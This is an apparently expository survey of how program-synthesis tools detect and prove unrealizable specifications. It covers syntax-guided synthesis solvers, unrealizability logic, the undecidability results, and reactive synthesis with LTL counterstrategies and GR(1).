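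The 2014 interchange format for syntax-guided synthesis used "(fail)" for every unsuccessful run. In version 2.1, a solver prints "infeasible" if it is certain that no solution exists and "fail" if it merely did not find one. The format does not define what makes an "infeasible" answer correct, and the answer is a single word with no witness. The *SynthResult* page in the documentation for the solver cvc5 likewise distinguishes between a query with a solution, a query with no solution and an unknown result.

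The cvc5 code for single-invocation specifications, mainly by Reynolds, Mohamed and Preiner (2021), gives the negated specification to a fresh copy of the solver. The code warns that the specification "is" infeasible if the result is "sat", and that it "may be" infeasible if the result is "unknown". Neither warning includes the failing input, although a "sat" result normally comes with one. A user who wants the input can give the negated specification to a solver directly and ask for the values, as in the equal-split example.

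By default, this code skips the check when a grammar restricts the program. An input with no acceptable output would still rule out every program in the grammar. But a grammar can also make a specification impossible even when every input has an acceptable output, and proving that requires other methods.

### A compiler that warns about missing outputs

A programmer is more likely to notice an impossible specification if the warning appears where the code is written. Kuncak and colleagues added a "choose" construct to the programming language Scala. The programmer states the conditions that values must meet, and the compiler generates code to compute those values. The researchers call the method complete because, for the classes of conditions it covers, it finds suitable code whenever such code exists.

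For each use of "choose", the compiler produces a precondition and code. The precondition is true for exactly the inputs that have an acceptable output, and the code returns one for each of them. The compiler then checks whether any input violates the precondition. If so, it prints a warning with an example, and the generated program tests the precondition each time it runs.

One of their examples converts a number of seconds into hours, minutes and leftover seconds. When the programmer requires the hours to be at least 0 and less than 24, the compiler warns that the condition is "not satisfiable for variable assignment: totsec = 86400", which is exactly one day. Negative inputs fail too, so adding only an upper limit on totsec would still leave some inputs with no acceptable output. The full precondition is that totsec is at least 0 and less than 86,400.

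In another example, similar to the equal split, the programmer asks for a set to be divided into two parts of equal size that share no members. The compiler warns that sets with an odd number of members have no such division. If the programmer instead allows the sizes to differ by one, the compiler can prove that every set has an acceptable division. The programmer could also keep the equal sizes and accept only sets with an even number of members.

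The compiler also warns when an input has more than one acceptable output, which catches some specifications that are too weak. In the first draft of the time conversion, minutes and seconds could be as high as 60, and hours could be negative. The compiler reported two answers for an input of 0 seconds: zero hours, minutes and seconds, or −1 hours, 59 minutes and 60 seconds. Changing "at most 60" to "less than 60" in both places removed the warning. Multiple answers are not always a mistake, though, since most sets can be divided evenly in many ways.

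The method also covers some conditions that a solver cannot check for all inputs in advance. For example, a program may need to convert a position in a list into coordinates in a three-dimensional array whose dimensions are unknown until the program runs. The condition multiplies unknowns together, so the general question is undecidable, but it becomes linear once the dimensions are known. The generated code always terminates, and it either computes an answer or detects that none exists for those values. The programmer therefore learns about a bad input only when it occurs.

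### When no single input is at fault

Some specifications are impossible even though every input has an acceptable output and any function is allowed. For example, no function satisfies f(0) = 0, f(2) = 3 and f(x + 1) = f(x) + 1 for all x. Setting x to 0 gives f(1) = 1, and setting x to 1 then gives f(2) = 2, not 3. The conflict appears only when both values of x are used. The solver can still prove impossibility from a finite set of instances, which are copies of the requirements with particular values in place of x.

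In other cases no finite set is enough. Let f take natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) to natural numbers, and require that

f(x + 1) < f(x) for all x.

The requirement compares two calls to f, so it is not single-invocation. Any finite set of instances can be satisfied, so a solver that only adds instances will never reach a contradiction. For example, f(0) = 3, f(1) = 2, f(2) = 1 and f(3) = 0 satisfy the instances for x = 0, 1 and 2. In general, if the largest x in the set is n, f can start at n + 1 and fall by one at each step, reaching 0 at x = n + 1.

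Yet no such function exists, because it would have to keep decreasing forever without going below 0. The proof uses induction, which establishes a statement for 0 and then shows that whenever it is true for x it is also true for x + 1. The statement here is

f(x) + x ≤ f(0).

The inequality f(x) + x ≤ f(0) holds for x = 0 because both sides equal f(0). Moving from x to x + 1 raises x by one and lowers f(x) by at least one, so the sum cannot grow and the inequality still holds. At x = f(0) + 1, it becomes f(x) + f(0) + 1 ≤ f(0), which would make f(x) negative.

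For any particular f(0), a finite number of steps is enough to reach a contradiction. If f(0) is 5, the contradiction appears by f(6). But f(0) could always be higher, so no fixed number of steps rules out every f. Induction covers all starting values with one argument, but it relies on the statement f(x) + x ≤ f(0). The specification doesn't include this statement, so a tool must either receive it or find it. If negative results are allowed, the requirement is realizable, for instance by f(x) = −x.

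*Recursion Synthesis with Unrealizability Witnesses* (Farzan, Lette and Nicolet, 2022) presents a method for synthesizing recursive functions over data structures. The method either finds a program or reports that the problem is unsolvable and provides a witness.

### Programs from proofs

Deductive synthesis uses a theorem prover to prove that every input has an acceptable output, and extracts a program from the proof. The prover assumes the opposite and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. It attaches to each consequence the expression it is currently using for the output, and the expression attached to the contradiction is the program. If the proof splits into cases, the program contains an if-then-else. Such provers can reason about relations that the user introduces as well as arithmetic.

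A specification often mentions things that the program must not use. Otherwise, a program could simply call a function that the specification defines as returning the right answer. Hajdu, Hozzová and colleagues (2026), in *Completeness of Synthesis Under Realizability Assumptions Using Superposition*, therefore let the user mark some symbols as "uncomputable", which means that they may appear in the specification but not in the program. (A symbol can have this label even if it stands for something a computer could calculate.)

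In one example, a workshop called Vampire takes place on Friday and one called PAAR on Saturday, and today is one of those days. The program must name today's workshop without testing directly whether a workshop is taking place. An obvious solution is "if today is Friday then Vampire, else PAAR", but an earlier proof method could miss it. The prover could conclude from the facts about the two days that one of the workshops is taking place, a conclusion that no longer mentions the day. To choose between the workshops, the program would then have to test whether Vampire is taking place, which the user has forbidden.

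Hajdu and colleagues have the prover deal with the forbidden symbols first, so that the remaining case distinctions use only permitted symbols, such as the day. A permitted expression inside a forbidden one can interfere with this, so they add a rule that replaces the permitted expression with a variable and records separately what the variable stands for.

The new method is provably sound, so every program it produces satisfies the specification. It is also provably complete assuming realizability, so if any program without recursion satisfies the specification using only permitted symbols, the method will find one. The earlier method was sound but not complete.

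The completeness theorem guarantees that the prover will find a program of the permitted kind if one exists. So if the prover runs out of new consequences without finding a program, no such program exists. But when none exists, the prover may also keep producing consequences forever and never give an answer. Even a completed search would not rule out a recursive program, because the theorem covers only programs without recursion. Hajdu and colleagues leave recursive programs, and the induction needed to reason about them, to future work.

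## How can infinitely many programs all be shown to fail?

When only the grammar makes a specification impossible, no witness input exists. A solver has to show that every program in the grammar fails on at least one input. There may be infinitely many programs, and different programs may fail on different inputs. Hu and colleagues published what they believe was the first method for doing this when the programs compute infinitely many different functions.

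### Grammars and the search loop

A syntax-guided synthesis (SyGuS) problem consists of a logical formula, which the function f must satisfy on every input, and a grammar, which determines how f may be written. One of Hu and colleagues' grammars is

Start ::= Start + Start | x | y | 0 | 1

"Start" is a nonterminal, a placeholder for an expression. The vertical bar means "or", so there are five ways, called productions, to fill the placeholder. The first production gives Start + Start, and filling those two placeholders with x and 1 gives x + 1. Because the first production contains Start, expressions can grow without limit.

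Because f must be correct on every input, a single input with no acceptable output makes the specification unrealizable. *Program Synthesis for Non-Linear Real Arithmetic* (2026) gives the example 0.9 < x² + y² < 1, where the input x and the output y are real numbers. No y works for x = 2, so cvc5 reports that the specification is unrealizable and returns no program, even though every x strictly between −1 and 1 has an acceptable y. The paper's method produces a program that works for the inputs that have an answer and can detect those that don't. Kuncak and colleagues' compiler does the same for linear conditions.

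Many SyGuS tools search for f with a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The tool keeps a finite list of example inputs and alternates between two steps:

1. A synthesizer looks for an expression that is correct on every input in the list. If there is none, the problem is impossible.
2. An SMT solver looks for an input on which that expression is wrong. If there is none, the expression is a solution. Otherwise the tool adds the input to the list and returns to step 1.

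The verdict in step 1 is safe because any expression that is correct on all inputs must be correct on the listed ones. But step 1 is also the hard step, because the synthesizer may have to rule out infinitely many expressions, while the solver in step 2 checks a single known one.

### Four inputs that rule out every sum

Suppose the task is to return the larger of x and y using the grammar above. Every expression in the grammar adds up some number of x's, y's and 1's, so it equals ax + by + c, where a, b and c are natural numbers. Three inputs determine all three numbers:

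- On (0, 0) the answer must be 0, so c = 0.
- On (0, 1) the answer must be 1, so b = 1.
- On (1, 0) the answer must be 1, so a = 1.

The only expression left is x + y, which returns 2 on the input (1, 1) instead of 1. Four inputs are therefore enough to exclude infinitely many expressions.

All four are necessary. Without (0, 0), the constant 1 passes the other three. Without (0, 1), the expression x passes, and without (1, 0), y does. The search loop can discover the four inputs by itself, for example in this order:

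| Round | Inputs in the list | Expression that fits them | Input on which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | x + 1 | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1), (0, 0) | x + y | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) | y | (1, 0) |
| 4 | all four | none | |

In the fourth round, a person can use algebra to see that no program fits. A tool needs a general method that can show this for other grammars too.

### Turning the grammar into a program

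Hu and colleagues' tool, NOPE, translates the grammar into a program and gives it to an existing program analyzer. The program has a recursive function for each nonterminal, with one branch for each production. Nothing determines which branch a call takes, so the program is nondeterministic. The branch for addition calls the function twice and adds the results, and the branch for x returns the value of x.

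With the single example (0, 1), the program calls Start on x = 0 and y = 1 and then asserts that the result is wrong. Each run corresponds to one expression. A run that takes the addition branch, then the x branch, then the 1 branch corresponds to x + 1. It returns 1, which is correct, so the assertion fails. If the assertion holds in every possible run, every expression in the grammar is wrong on (0, 1).

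When there are several examples, a single expression has to be correct on all of them. If the program called Start separately for each input, it could take the y branch for (0, 1) and the x branch for (1, 0), and both results would be correct but come from different expressions. NOPE avoids this by passing all the inputs to one call, which takes the same branches for each input. The program then asserts that at least one result is wrong.

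For the four inputs of the maximum problem, the analyzer, SeaHorn, took about half a second to prove that the assertion always holds. An analyzer can cover infinitely many runs by finding a property that every branch preserves. One suitable property here is that the results on (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as the results on (0, 1) and (1, 0). The expressions x, y, 0 and 1 all have this property, and so does the sum of any two expressions that have it. The maximum function lacks it, since 0 + 1 does not equal 1 + 1.

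When SeaHorn reports that the assertion always holds, the report is correct. But SeaHorn overestimates what a program can do, so it may report a failing run that does not exist. NOPE therefore uses SeaHorn only to prove impossibility and runs a separate synthesizer to find candidate expressions. The way a user writes the grammar can also affect the result. On some problems, SeaHorn failed to find a proof when the grammar allowed "not" and "and" in conditions. Hu and colleagues deleted those two productions, and SeaHorn then found the proof. The deletion did not change what the grammar could express, because nested conditionals can replace both operators.

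The researchers tested NOPE on 132 variants of 60 problems from a synthesis competition. They restricted each grammar so that it no longer contained a solution but still generated infinitely many expressions. NOPE proved 59 of the 132 impossible, in 15.6 seconds on average, while the existing SyGuS solvers timed out on all of them.

NOPE succeeded whenever the grammar had at most 15 productions and the proof needed at most 9 examples. Its running time appeared to grow exponentially with the number of examples. Proving that the maximum of two numbers needs a conditional took 1.5 seconds. Proving that the maximum of three numbers needs more than one conditional took 59 seconds and 9 examples. For the maximum of four numbers, NOPE timed out after collecting 17 examples.

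### Solving for every possible output

*Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* replaces the translated program with equations about sets of outputs. In one of its examples, the task is to compute 2x + 2 with the grammar

Start ::= x + x + x + Start | 0

Let S be the set of values that the grammar's expressions can return on the input x = 1. The second production puts 0 in S, and the first adds v + 3 to S for every v already in it. S is the smallest set that meets both conditions, which is {0, 3, 6, …}. The required output is 4, and an SMT solver can confirm that no natural number k satisfies 3k = 4, so every program in the grammar fails on this input.

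With several inputs, the elements of S are lists of outputs. Take the four inputs of the maximum problem in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1). The expression x returns the list (0, 0, 1, 1), y returns (0, 1, 0, 1), and 1 returns (1, 1, 1, 1). S contains exactly the lists of the form

a(0, 0, 1, 1) + b(0, 1, 0, 1) + c(1, 1, 1, 1)

where a, b and c are natural numbers. The required list is (0, 1, 1, 1), which does not have this form.

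A set like this is called semi-linear. It is a union of finitely many sets, each containing every sum of a fixed list and natural-number multiples of certain other lists. Repeated substitution would never finish building S, because each round adds one more multiple. The paper's tool, NAY, uses a version of Newton's method to compute the whole infinite set in at most as many rounds as the grammar has nonterminals.

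Conditionals complicate the equations because an if-then-else may take its "then" branch on some inputs and its "else" branch on others, so its list of outputs can mix entries from both. NAY tracks the patterns of true and false that the conditions can produce. There are at most 2ⁿ patterns for n inputs, so the search for new ones must end.

For linear integer arithmetic, with or without conditionals, an algorithm can therefore always decide whether some expression in a grammar fits a given finite list of examples. NOPE cannot guarantee this, because its analyzer may run forever or return "unknown". If an expression does fit, the current examples are not enough to prove impossibility, so NAY adds another example and tries again.

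In other kinds of arithmetic or logic, the same equations can yield an approximation, a set that contains all the possible outputs and perhaps some extra ones. If this set contains no acceptable output, the problem is impossible. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because that output may be one of the extras. NAY's second mode writes the equations as logical rules called constrained Horn clauses and gives them to a solver inside Z3 that may not reach an answer.

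Such rules can also describe languages other than arithmetic. In semantics-guided synthesis, which Kim and others introduced in 2021, the user defines both the grammar and the meaning of each construct. Users can therefore pose problems about small languages that no solver has built in, but proofs of impossibility again depend on an external solver.

NAY and NOPE were each run five times on the same 132 problems, with different random examples each time. A tool was counted as solving a problem if any of its five runs succeeded.

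| What the grammar lacks | Problems | NOPE | NAY, exact mode | NAY, both modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more conditional | 57 | 13 | 8 | 13 |
| One more addition | 30 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Suitable constants | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 132 | 59 | 65 | 70 |

The paper's text attributes all 70 proofs to the exact mode, but its detailed results show 65 for that mode and five more that only the Horn-clause mode found. The exact mode handled grammars with up to 29 nonterminals, compared with three for NOPE. But it solved no problem that needed more than four examples, because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patterns, which doubles with each example. The Horn-clause mode solved the same 59 problems as NOPE and was 19 times as fast on average.

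### Proving that a program is the cheapest possible

Many of these test problems come from using impossibility proofs to show that a correct program is also optimal by some measure, such as the number of conditionals. For example, one conditional is enough to compute the maximum of two numbers, and the four-input proof shows that the program needs at least one. This result applies only to that grammar and that measure. In a language with a built-in maximum function, the program would need no conditional.

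Such a minimum can easily be wrong if no one has proved it. While testing NAY, the researchers discovered that three of the 132 supposedly impossible problems had solutions. All three came from the group whose grammars allowed one addition fewer than the number thought necessary, so that number was too high. NOPE had timed out on all three, which shows that a timeout does not mean a problem is impossible. The researchers lowered the limit by one more addition, and NAY then proved the corrected problems impossible.

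### A logic for sets of programs

NOPE's proof is hidden inside its analyzer, so a user learns that no program works but not why. Kim, D'Antoni and Reps (2023), in *Unrealizability Logic*, set out rules for writing such proofs explicitly. They started from Hoare logic, a standard system for proving facts about a single program. A Hoare triple

{P} s {Q}

means that if program s starts in a state where P is true and finishes, then Q is true at the end. In unrealizability logic, a set of programs S takes the place of s, and the triple holds if the ordinary triple holds for every program in S. To prove a task impossible, one puts the inputs in P and the statement that the result is wrong in Q.

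One of their examples uses this grammar, in which a semicolon means "and then":

Start ::= S2 | S3

S2 ::= S2; S2 | x := x + 2

S3 ::= S3; S3 | x := x + 3

A program from this grammar adds 2 to x one or more times, or adds 3 one or more times, but never mixes the two. The task is to turn a multiple of 6 into a number that is one more than a multiple of 6. To show that this is impossible, one has to prove

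{x is a multiple of 6} Start {x is not one more than a multiple of 6}.

The proof has five steps:

1. Every program from Start comes from S2 or S3, so it is enough to prove the triple for each of them.
2. For S2, assume the hypothesis {x is even} S2 {x is even}.
3. Check the hypothesis against both productions of S2. The assignment x := x + 2 keeps an even number even. In S2; S2, the hypothesis applies to the first part and then again to the second. By induction, it is true of every program from S2.
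4. The same argument proves {x is a multiple of 3} S3 {x is a multiple of 3}.
5. A multiple of 6 is both even and a multiple of 3. At the end, x is therefore still even or still a multiple of 3, and a number that is one more than a multiple of 6 is neither.

Choosing the hypothesis is the creative part. The triple to be proved would not work as its own hypothesis for S2, because x might be 2 after the first half of S2; S2. Since 2 is not a multiple of 6, the hypothesis would not apply to the second half.

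A task with several inputs needs a way to run one program on all of them. Suppose the programs can only set x to a constant, and the task is to leave x unchanged. For each starting value there is a program that works, such as x := 7 when x is already 7, but no program works for two different values. Kim and colleagues therefore give each input its own numbered copy of x:

{x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2} Start {x₁ ≠ 1 or x₂ ≠ 2}

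Every program in the grammar gives both copies the same final value, so that value is wrong for at least one copy. NOPE uses the same idea when it computes results side by side.

Loops are harder for NOPE's translation. For example, a grammar might contain two programs, one that keeps adding 2 to x until it reaches at least 100 and one that keeps adding 3. In a simple translation, the choice between 2 and 3 could change on each pass through the loop, so the analyzer would also consider runs that mix 2s and 3s, which neither program can produce. Preventing this requires recording every earlier choice. In unrealizability logic, one can instead reason about the two programs separately, using the evenness of x for one loop and its divisibility by 3 for the other.

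### When no finite list of examples is enough

Even with a perfect synthesizer, the search loop never finishes on an impossible problem if each finite list of examples has some program that fits it. One such problem is to return a number larger than the input using only constants. Another is to set x equal to y with a grammar of chained conditionals that can only compare y with fixed numbers and assign a fixed number to x in each case. A program can have a separate case for each input on a finite list, but it has only finitely many cases, so it cannot be correct for every y.

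In unrealizability logic, the list of inputs can be infinite. *Automating Unrealizability Logic* (Nagy, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a list in which x starts at 0 and y takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on. The proof shows by induction that every program in the grammar has a bound n larger than every final value of x. An assignment such as x := 2 has a bound because x ends with the same value on every input. A conditional takes each final value from one of its two branches, so the larger of the branches' bounds works for the whole conditional. The values of y have no upper bound, so x and y must differ on some input.

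The logic is sound, meaning that every triple it proves is true. Kim and colleagues also published a proof of relative completeness, which means that every true triple has a proof, given some way to decide whether any formula used in the proof is true. No algorithm can do this for every formula of integer arithmetic. Nagy and colleagues found an error in the original paper and report that its rules are incomplete for programs with loops. The theorem still holds for programs without loops.

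### Finding the proofs automatically

A proof in this logic requires choosing which rule to apply at each step and which fact to use as the hypothesis for each nonterminal. Nagy and colleagues showed that, in a modified version of the logic, the grammar alone determines a suitable order for the rules. Their tool, Wuldo, first builds this skeleton of the proof, leaving blanks for the hypotheses, which they call summaries. If the user supplies the summaries, the tool generates formulas for a solver to check. If not, it treats the blanks as a new SyGuS problem and uses a synthesizer to fill them, so that a solution to the new problem proves the original has none.

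When the user supplies summaries, Wuldo can prove results that earlier tools cannot, including facts about infinitely many programs running on infinitely many inputs. It can find the summaries itself only in some cases.

A summary can also serve in more than one proof. In one of Nagy and colleagues' examples, the task is to set x to 5 with the grammar

S ::= x := E | x := E + 1 | x := E + 2

E ::= 0 | E + 3

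The useful summary is that E is always a multiple of 3. The first production of S can therefore set x only to a multiple of 3, and the second only to one more than a multiple of 3. Since 5 is neither, a synthesizer can discard both productions and search only the third, where E = 3 gives the answer. Proving that the first two productions fail thus speeds up the search even though a solution exists. Verification was 1.96 times as fast when Wuldo reused summaries it had already proved instead of proving them again.

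### Two inputs that look the same to the program

Farzan and colleagues look for a different kind of evidence that is easier for a user to understand. In the problems they study, the user supplies a reference function, which gives the right answers, and a template for a new recursive function. The template has blanks for the tool to fill and expresses what the user wants from the new function, such as a particular running time.

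In one example, the reference function finds the smallest element of a list by examining every element. The user knows that the list is in increasing order and wants a constant-time version. The template therefore returns b₁(a) for a list with the single element a, and b₂(a) for a longer list that begins with a. The tool has to find the functions b₁ and b₂, neither of which receives the rest of the list as input.

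The tool first simplifies the problem by replacing the smallest element of the rest of the list with a variable v. The requirement becomes

b₂(a) = the smaller of a and v.

This is impossible if v can be any number. When a = 5, b₂(5) must be 3 if v = 3, but 5 if v = 7. These two assignments together form a witness. Each has an acceptable answer on its own, but b₂ receives the same argument in both cases and cannot return two different results.

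The tool then checks whether the witness also applies to the original problem. Here it does not, because an ordered list that begins with 5 cannot contain a 3. From the ordering, the tool can infer that a is never larger than v, and it adds this fact to the simplified problem. The task is now possible, with b₂(a) = a.

If the user had not promised an ordered list, the witness would be genuine. The lists [5, 3] and [5, 7] have different smallest elements but the same first number, and b₂ receives only that number. A programmer can understand this without knowing anything about the solver. It also suggests the possible repairs of requiring ordered lists or letting the function read more of the list.

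The SE²GIS algorithm combines two loops. One looks for a solution and uses counterexamples to rule out wrong candidates. The other looks for a witness, and whenever a witness does not apply to the original problem, the tool uses it to improve the simplified version. Farzan and colleagues say that earlier work on evidence of impossibility did not suit this purpose because it dealt with grammars that were not expressive enough.

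### Why some impossible problems have no proof

None of these methods can succeed on every impossible problem. Kim and colleagues prove this even for grammars without loops, using two-counter machines. These are very simple computers that follow a fixed list of instructions to increase, decrease and test two counters. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it eventually halts.

The proof turns each instruction into a production that performs the same step. Only the production for the halt instruction sets a variable h to 1, and the synthesis task is to set h to 1. If the machine halts, the sequence of productions corresponding to its steps is a program that solves the task, but if it never halts, no finite program does. An algorithm that could always recognize impossible synthesis problems could therefore always recognize machines that never halt, which no algorithm can do.

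If a problem is possible, searching through programs in order of size will eventually solve it, as long as a solver can check any single program. No method can eventually prove the impossibility of every impossible problem. If one existed, it could run alongside the search, and one of the two would always finish. Together they would decide whether any given problem is possible, which no algorithm can do. Hajdu and colleagues' completeness theorem likewise covers only possible problems.

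If every variable has a finite range, as an 8-bit integer does, a program amounts to a finite table from starting states to final states, and there are only finitely many tables. An algorithm can collect the tables that each nonterminal can produce until no new ones appear. Kim and colleagues prove that this makes it decidable whether a problem is impossible, even with loops, and that every impossible problem of this kind has a proof in their logic. The computation may still be far too large to carry out, since a single 8-bit variable allows 256²⁵⁶ different tables, a number with 617 digits.

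In practice, tools prove some unsolvable problems impossible and time out on others. *Accelerating Protocol Synthesis and Detecting Unrealizability with Interpretation Reduction* (2025) tests this on protocols, which users supply as sketches with holes for a synthesizer to fill. The researchers altered solvable sketches to produce 123 impossible ones. They removed productions from the grammar in some, which a richer grammar could make solvable again, and changed the fixed parts of the sketch in others so that no grammar could supply a solution. Their tool, PolySemist, proved 80 of the 123 impossible and timed out after an hour on the other 43. An existing tool, Scythe, recognized 16 as impossible, all of them particularly easy to detect.

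## How can a system that runs forever be impossible to build?

The programs discussed so far take an input, return an output and stop. A traffic-light controller or an autopilot keeps running, receiving an input and producing an output at every step without knowing what the next input will be. Computer scientists call such systems reactive, and reactive synthesis means building one automatically from a specification. No method can prove every unsolvable syntax-guided problem unsolvable. For a large class of reactive specifications, however, an algorithm can always decide whether a suitable system exists, and when none does, there is always a finite proof of that.

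*The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (Jacobs, Pérez et al., 2022) traces the modern definition of the problem to the logician Alonzo Church, who posed it in 1957. Given a required relation between an infinite stream of inputs and an infinite stream of outputs, the task is to construct a circuit whose outputs always satisfy the relation, or to determine that no such circuit exists.

### Requirements about time

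Most tools for reactive synthesis accept specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977. LTL adds a few operators about time to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if". The examples here need three of them:

- G p means that p is true at every step from now on ("always").
- F p means that p is true now or at some later step ("eventually").
- X p means that p is true at the next step.

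The operators can be nested. G(request → F grant) requires that a grant eventually follows every request. G F p requires p to be true infinitely often, because at every step there must still be an occurrence of p to come.

A specification also has to divide the signals into inputs, which the environment controls, and outputs, which the system controls. The environment is everything outside the system, such as users, sensors and other machines.

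### Predicting the next input

Suppose that the output must be on now exactly when the input is on at the next step:

G(out ↔ X in)

This is a variant of the earlier task in which a system had to match a signal before receiving it. The specification is satisfiable, since shifting any stream of inputs one step earlier gives a matching stream of outputs. But it is unrealizable, because the environment can wait for the output and then send the opposite input, which makes every possible system violate the specification by the second step.

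Swapping the roles of the signals makes the task easy. In G(in ↔ X out), the output must repeat the previous input, so a system needs only one bit of memory. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) uses this as its example of a realizable specification, in which the system must answer each request with a grant one step later. However, the paper's formal definition assigns the request to the system and the grant to the environment, which, read literally, gives the impossible version. A solver would detect the mistake immediately, but a human reader may miss it because the formula is the same in both versions.

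The order of moves within a step can matter too. The earlier task would be easy if the system saw the signal first, because the system could copy it.

### A game between the system and the environment

Realizability can be treated as a game between a system and its environment. In each round, the environment chooses an input and the system chooses an output. The game never ends, and the system wins if the infinite sequence of inputs and outputs satisfies the specification. A strategy is a rule that fixes a player's next move for every possible history. An implementation of the specification is a strategy for the system that wins against every possible stream of inputs.

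If the specification is unrealizable, every strategy for the system fails on some stream of inputs, but that stream may differ between strategies. A counterstrategy is a single plan by which the environment forces every possible system to violate the specification. With one, a proof of impossibility would not have to deal with infinitely many systems separately.

In 1969 Büchi and Landweber proved that for specifications of this kind, which include every LTL formula, one of the two players always has a winning strategy that needs only finite memory. Every unrealizable LTL specification therefore has a counterstrategy that is a finite-state machine.

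The first part is easiest to see when a specification only forbids certain events. Let B be the set of positions from which the environment can force a forbidden event. From any position outside B, the system can answer every input with an output that keeps the game outside B. If it could not, some input would let the environment force the game into B, so the position would itself be in B. The environment therefore wins from every position in B, and the system wins from every other position by never entering B.

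Requirements with "eventually" need a longer argument, because no single moment shows that a request will never receive a grant. Synthesis tools usually translate the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the inputs and outputs and tracks what remains to be satisfied. In a parity automaton, each state has a number, and the play satisfies the formula if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. For G(request → F grant), the state "nothing pending" could have the number 0 and "request pending" the number 1. If the system keeps clearing its requests, 0 occurs infinitely often and the formula is satisfied. If a request stays pending forever, only 1 occurs infinitely often, so the environment wins.

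The automaton turns the specification into a parity game on a finite graph. The winner can choose each move based only on the current position, so a winning strategy for either player fits in a finite table with one move per position.

### What counterstrategies look like

*Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) describes a counterstrategy as a finite-state machine that reads the system's outputs and produces inputs that guarantee the specification is violated. For the prediction task, the machine needs one bit of memory to store the system's last output, and its next input is always the opposite of that output.

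The arbiter for a shared resource, described earlier, has an even simpler counterstrategy. With a cancel signal in place of the permission signal, its specification is:

G(request → F grant) and G(cancel → not grant)

The environment wins by sending a request at the first step and keeping cancel on forever. If the system ever issues a grant, it breaks the second requirement, and if it never does, it breaks the first. This counterstrategy doesn't depend on the system's outputs, because the same stream of inputs defeats every system. Kress-Gazit and Torfah call such a stream a countertrace and point out that some unrealizable specifications have none. The prediction task is one of them, since every stream of inputs has a matching stream of outputs.

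Two input streams are enough, however, to prove the prediction task impossible. Their first inputs are the same, but the second input is on in one stream and off in the other. A system has to choose its first output before it can tell the streams apart, so it fails on at least one. Farzan and colleagues use the same kind of witness for recursive functions, a pair of inputs that the program cannot distinguish but that need different results.

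Sometimes no finite list of streams is enough. Suppose that the system only has to predict the next input correctly once, at any step it likes:

F(out ↔ X in)

The environment still wins by always doing the opposite of what the system predicts. But in any finite list of different input streams, all the streams have diverged by some step. Kress-Gazit and Torfah present an argument that a system could wait until that step, recognize which stream it is receiving, and predict the next input correctly, which would satisfy the requirement on every stream in the list. A counterstrategy avoids this difficulty because it reacts to the system, and with one bit of memory it can represent infinitely many streams.

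Counterstrategies can be less obvious when several requirements interact. In an example that Alur and colleagues borrow from earlier work, the system must answer every request with a later grant and must issue a grant marked "valid" infinitely often. A "clear" signal from the environment forbids the valid mark at the current step and a grant at the next. The environment wins by keeping both request and clear on. The valid mark must then stay off, so the system can never issue a valid grant.

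A counterstrategy for a large specification may have too many states for a person to follow, so some tools instead look for a small set of conflicting requirements or a missing assumption about the environment.

### How expensive the question is

Deciding realizability for full LTL is possible but can be extremely slow. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that the problem is complete for doubly exponential time. This means that an algorithm can solve it in time that grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n depends on the length of the formula, and that every algorithm has this kind of growth in the worst case. This number is about 4 billion when n is 5 and about 18 billion billion when n is 6.

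One cause is the size of the automaton, which may have doubly exponentially many states. Křetínský and colleagues reduce the computation by building the automaton and solving the game at the same time. Their tool, SemML, uses machine learning to predict which parts of the game are likely to decide the winner and explores those first. A wrong prediction slows the search but does not affect the correctness of the verdict.

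Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that the problem becomes undecidable when a system consists of several components that each see only some of the inputs. Roughly, a specification can require two components to write out the steps of a computation without communicating, so that they can agree only if both follow it faithfully. Deciding whether suitable components exist would then decide whether the computation halts.

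In some cases, a short proof can still show that a system is impossible to build. If one component must reproduce a signal that only the other can see, two input streams that differ in that signal but look the same to the first component are enough to prove that this is impossible. For specifications that only forbid certain events, Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe a method that searches for sets of finite input sequences, of increasing length, on which every implementation must fail. Finding such a set proves that no implementation exists, but an unsuccessful search is inconclusive.

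### GR(1): a cheaper part of the logic

Many practical specifications fit a restricted form called generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). GR(1) can express most of the well-known patterns for LTL requirements, according to *Spectra* (Maoz and Ringert, 2019), which describes a specification language built on it. A GR(1) specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees by the system. Each concerns the starting state, a single step, or something that must happen infinitely often. Roughly, the system must meet its guarantees as long as the assumptions hold.

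Maoz and Ringert's main example is a Lego forklift. One assumption is that the station sensor's reading does not change while the motors are stopped. One guarantee is that the forklift never drives forward right after detecting an obstacle. The forklift was also originally required to always keep delivering cargo, but obstacles could block it repeatedly. They therefore weakened this requirement to "infinitely often, the forklift drops its cargo, or an obstacle or the emergency switch prevents it".

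A realizable specification could still be wrong. One synthesized controller made the robot try to lift cargo when it had already lifted some, which destroyed its lifting mechanism. The specification did not forbid this, so the researchers added a guarantee that did.

GR(1) synthesis takes polynomial time in the number of states, but each additional on/off signal doubles that number, so 20 signals give about a million states. Solvers therefore usually represent sets of states with compact formulas instead of listing every state.

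### Computing the winning region

A GR(1) solver computes the winning region, the set of states from which the system can win. GR(1) does not directly allow the formula in the resource example, G(request → F grant), but the user or a tool such as Spectra can replace it using an extra variable, "pending", which a request turns on and a grant turns off. The goal is then that pending is off infinitely often.

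The basic operation is to find the states from which the system can force the game into a given set in one step. This means that for every next input that the assumptions allow, the system has a permitted output that leads into the set. The solver uses this operation as follows:

1. Start with all states as candidates for the winning region.
2. Collect the candidates that satisfy the goal and from which the system can force the game into a candidate state.
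3. Add states from which the system can force the game into the collection. Repeat until there is nothing to add.
4. During step 3, also add "waiting" states. In these, a condition that the environment promised to meet infinitely often is currently false, and the system can force the game either to stay among such states or to enter the collection. If the game stays there forever, the environment has broken its promise, and the system wins.
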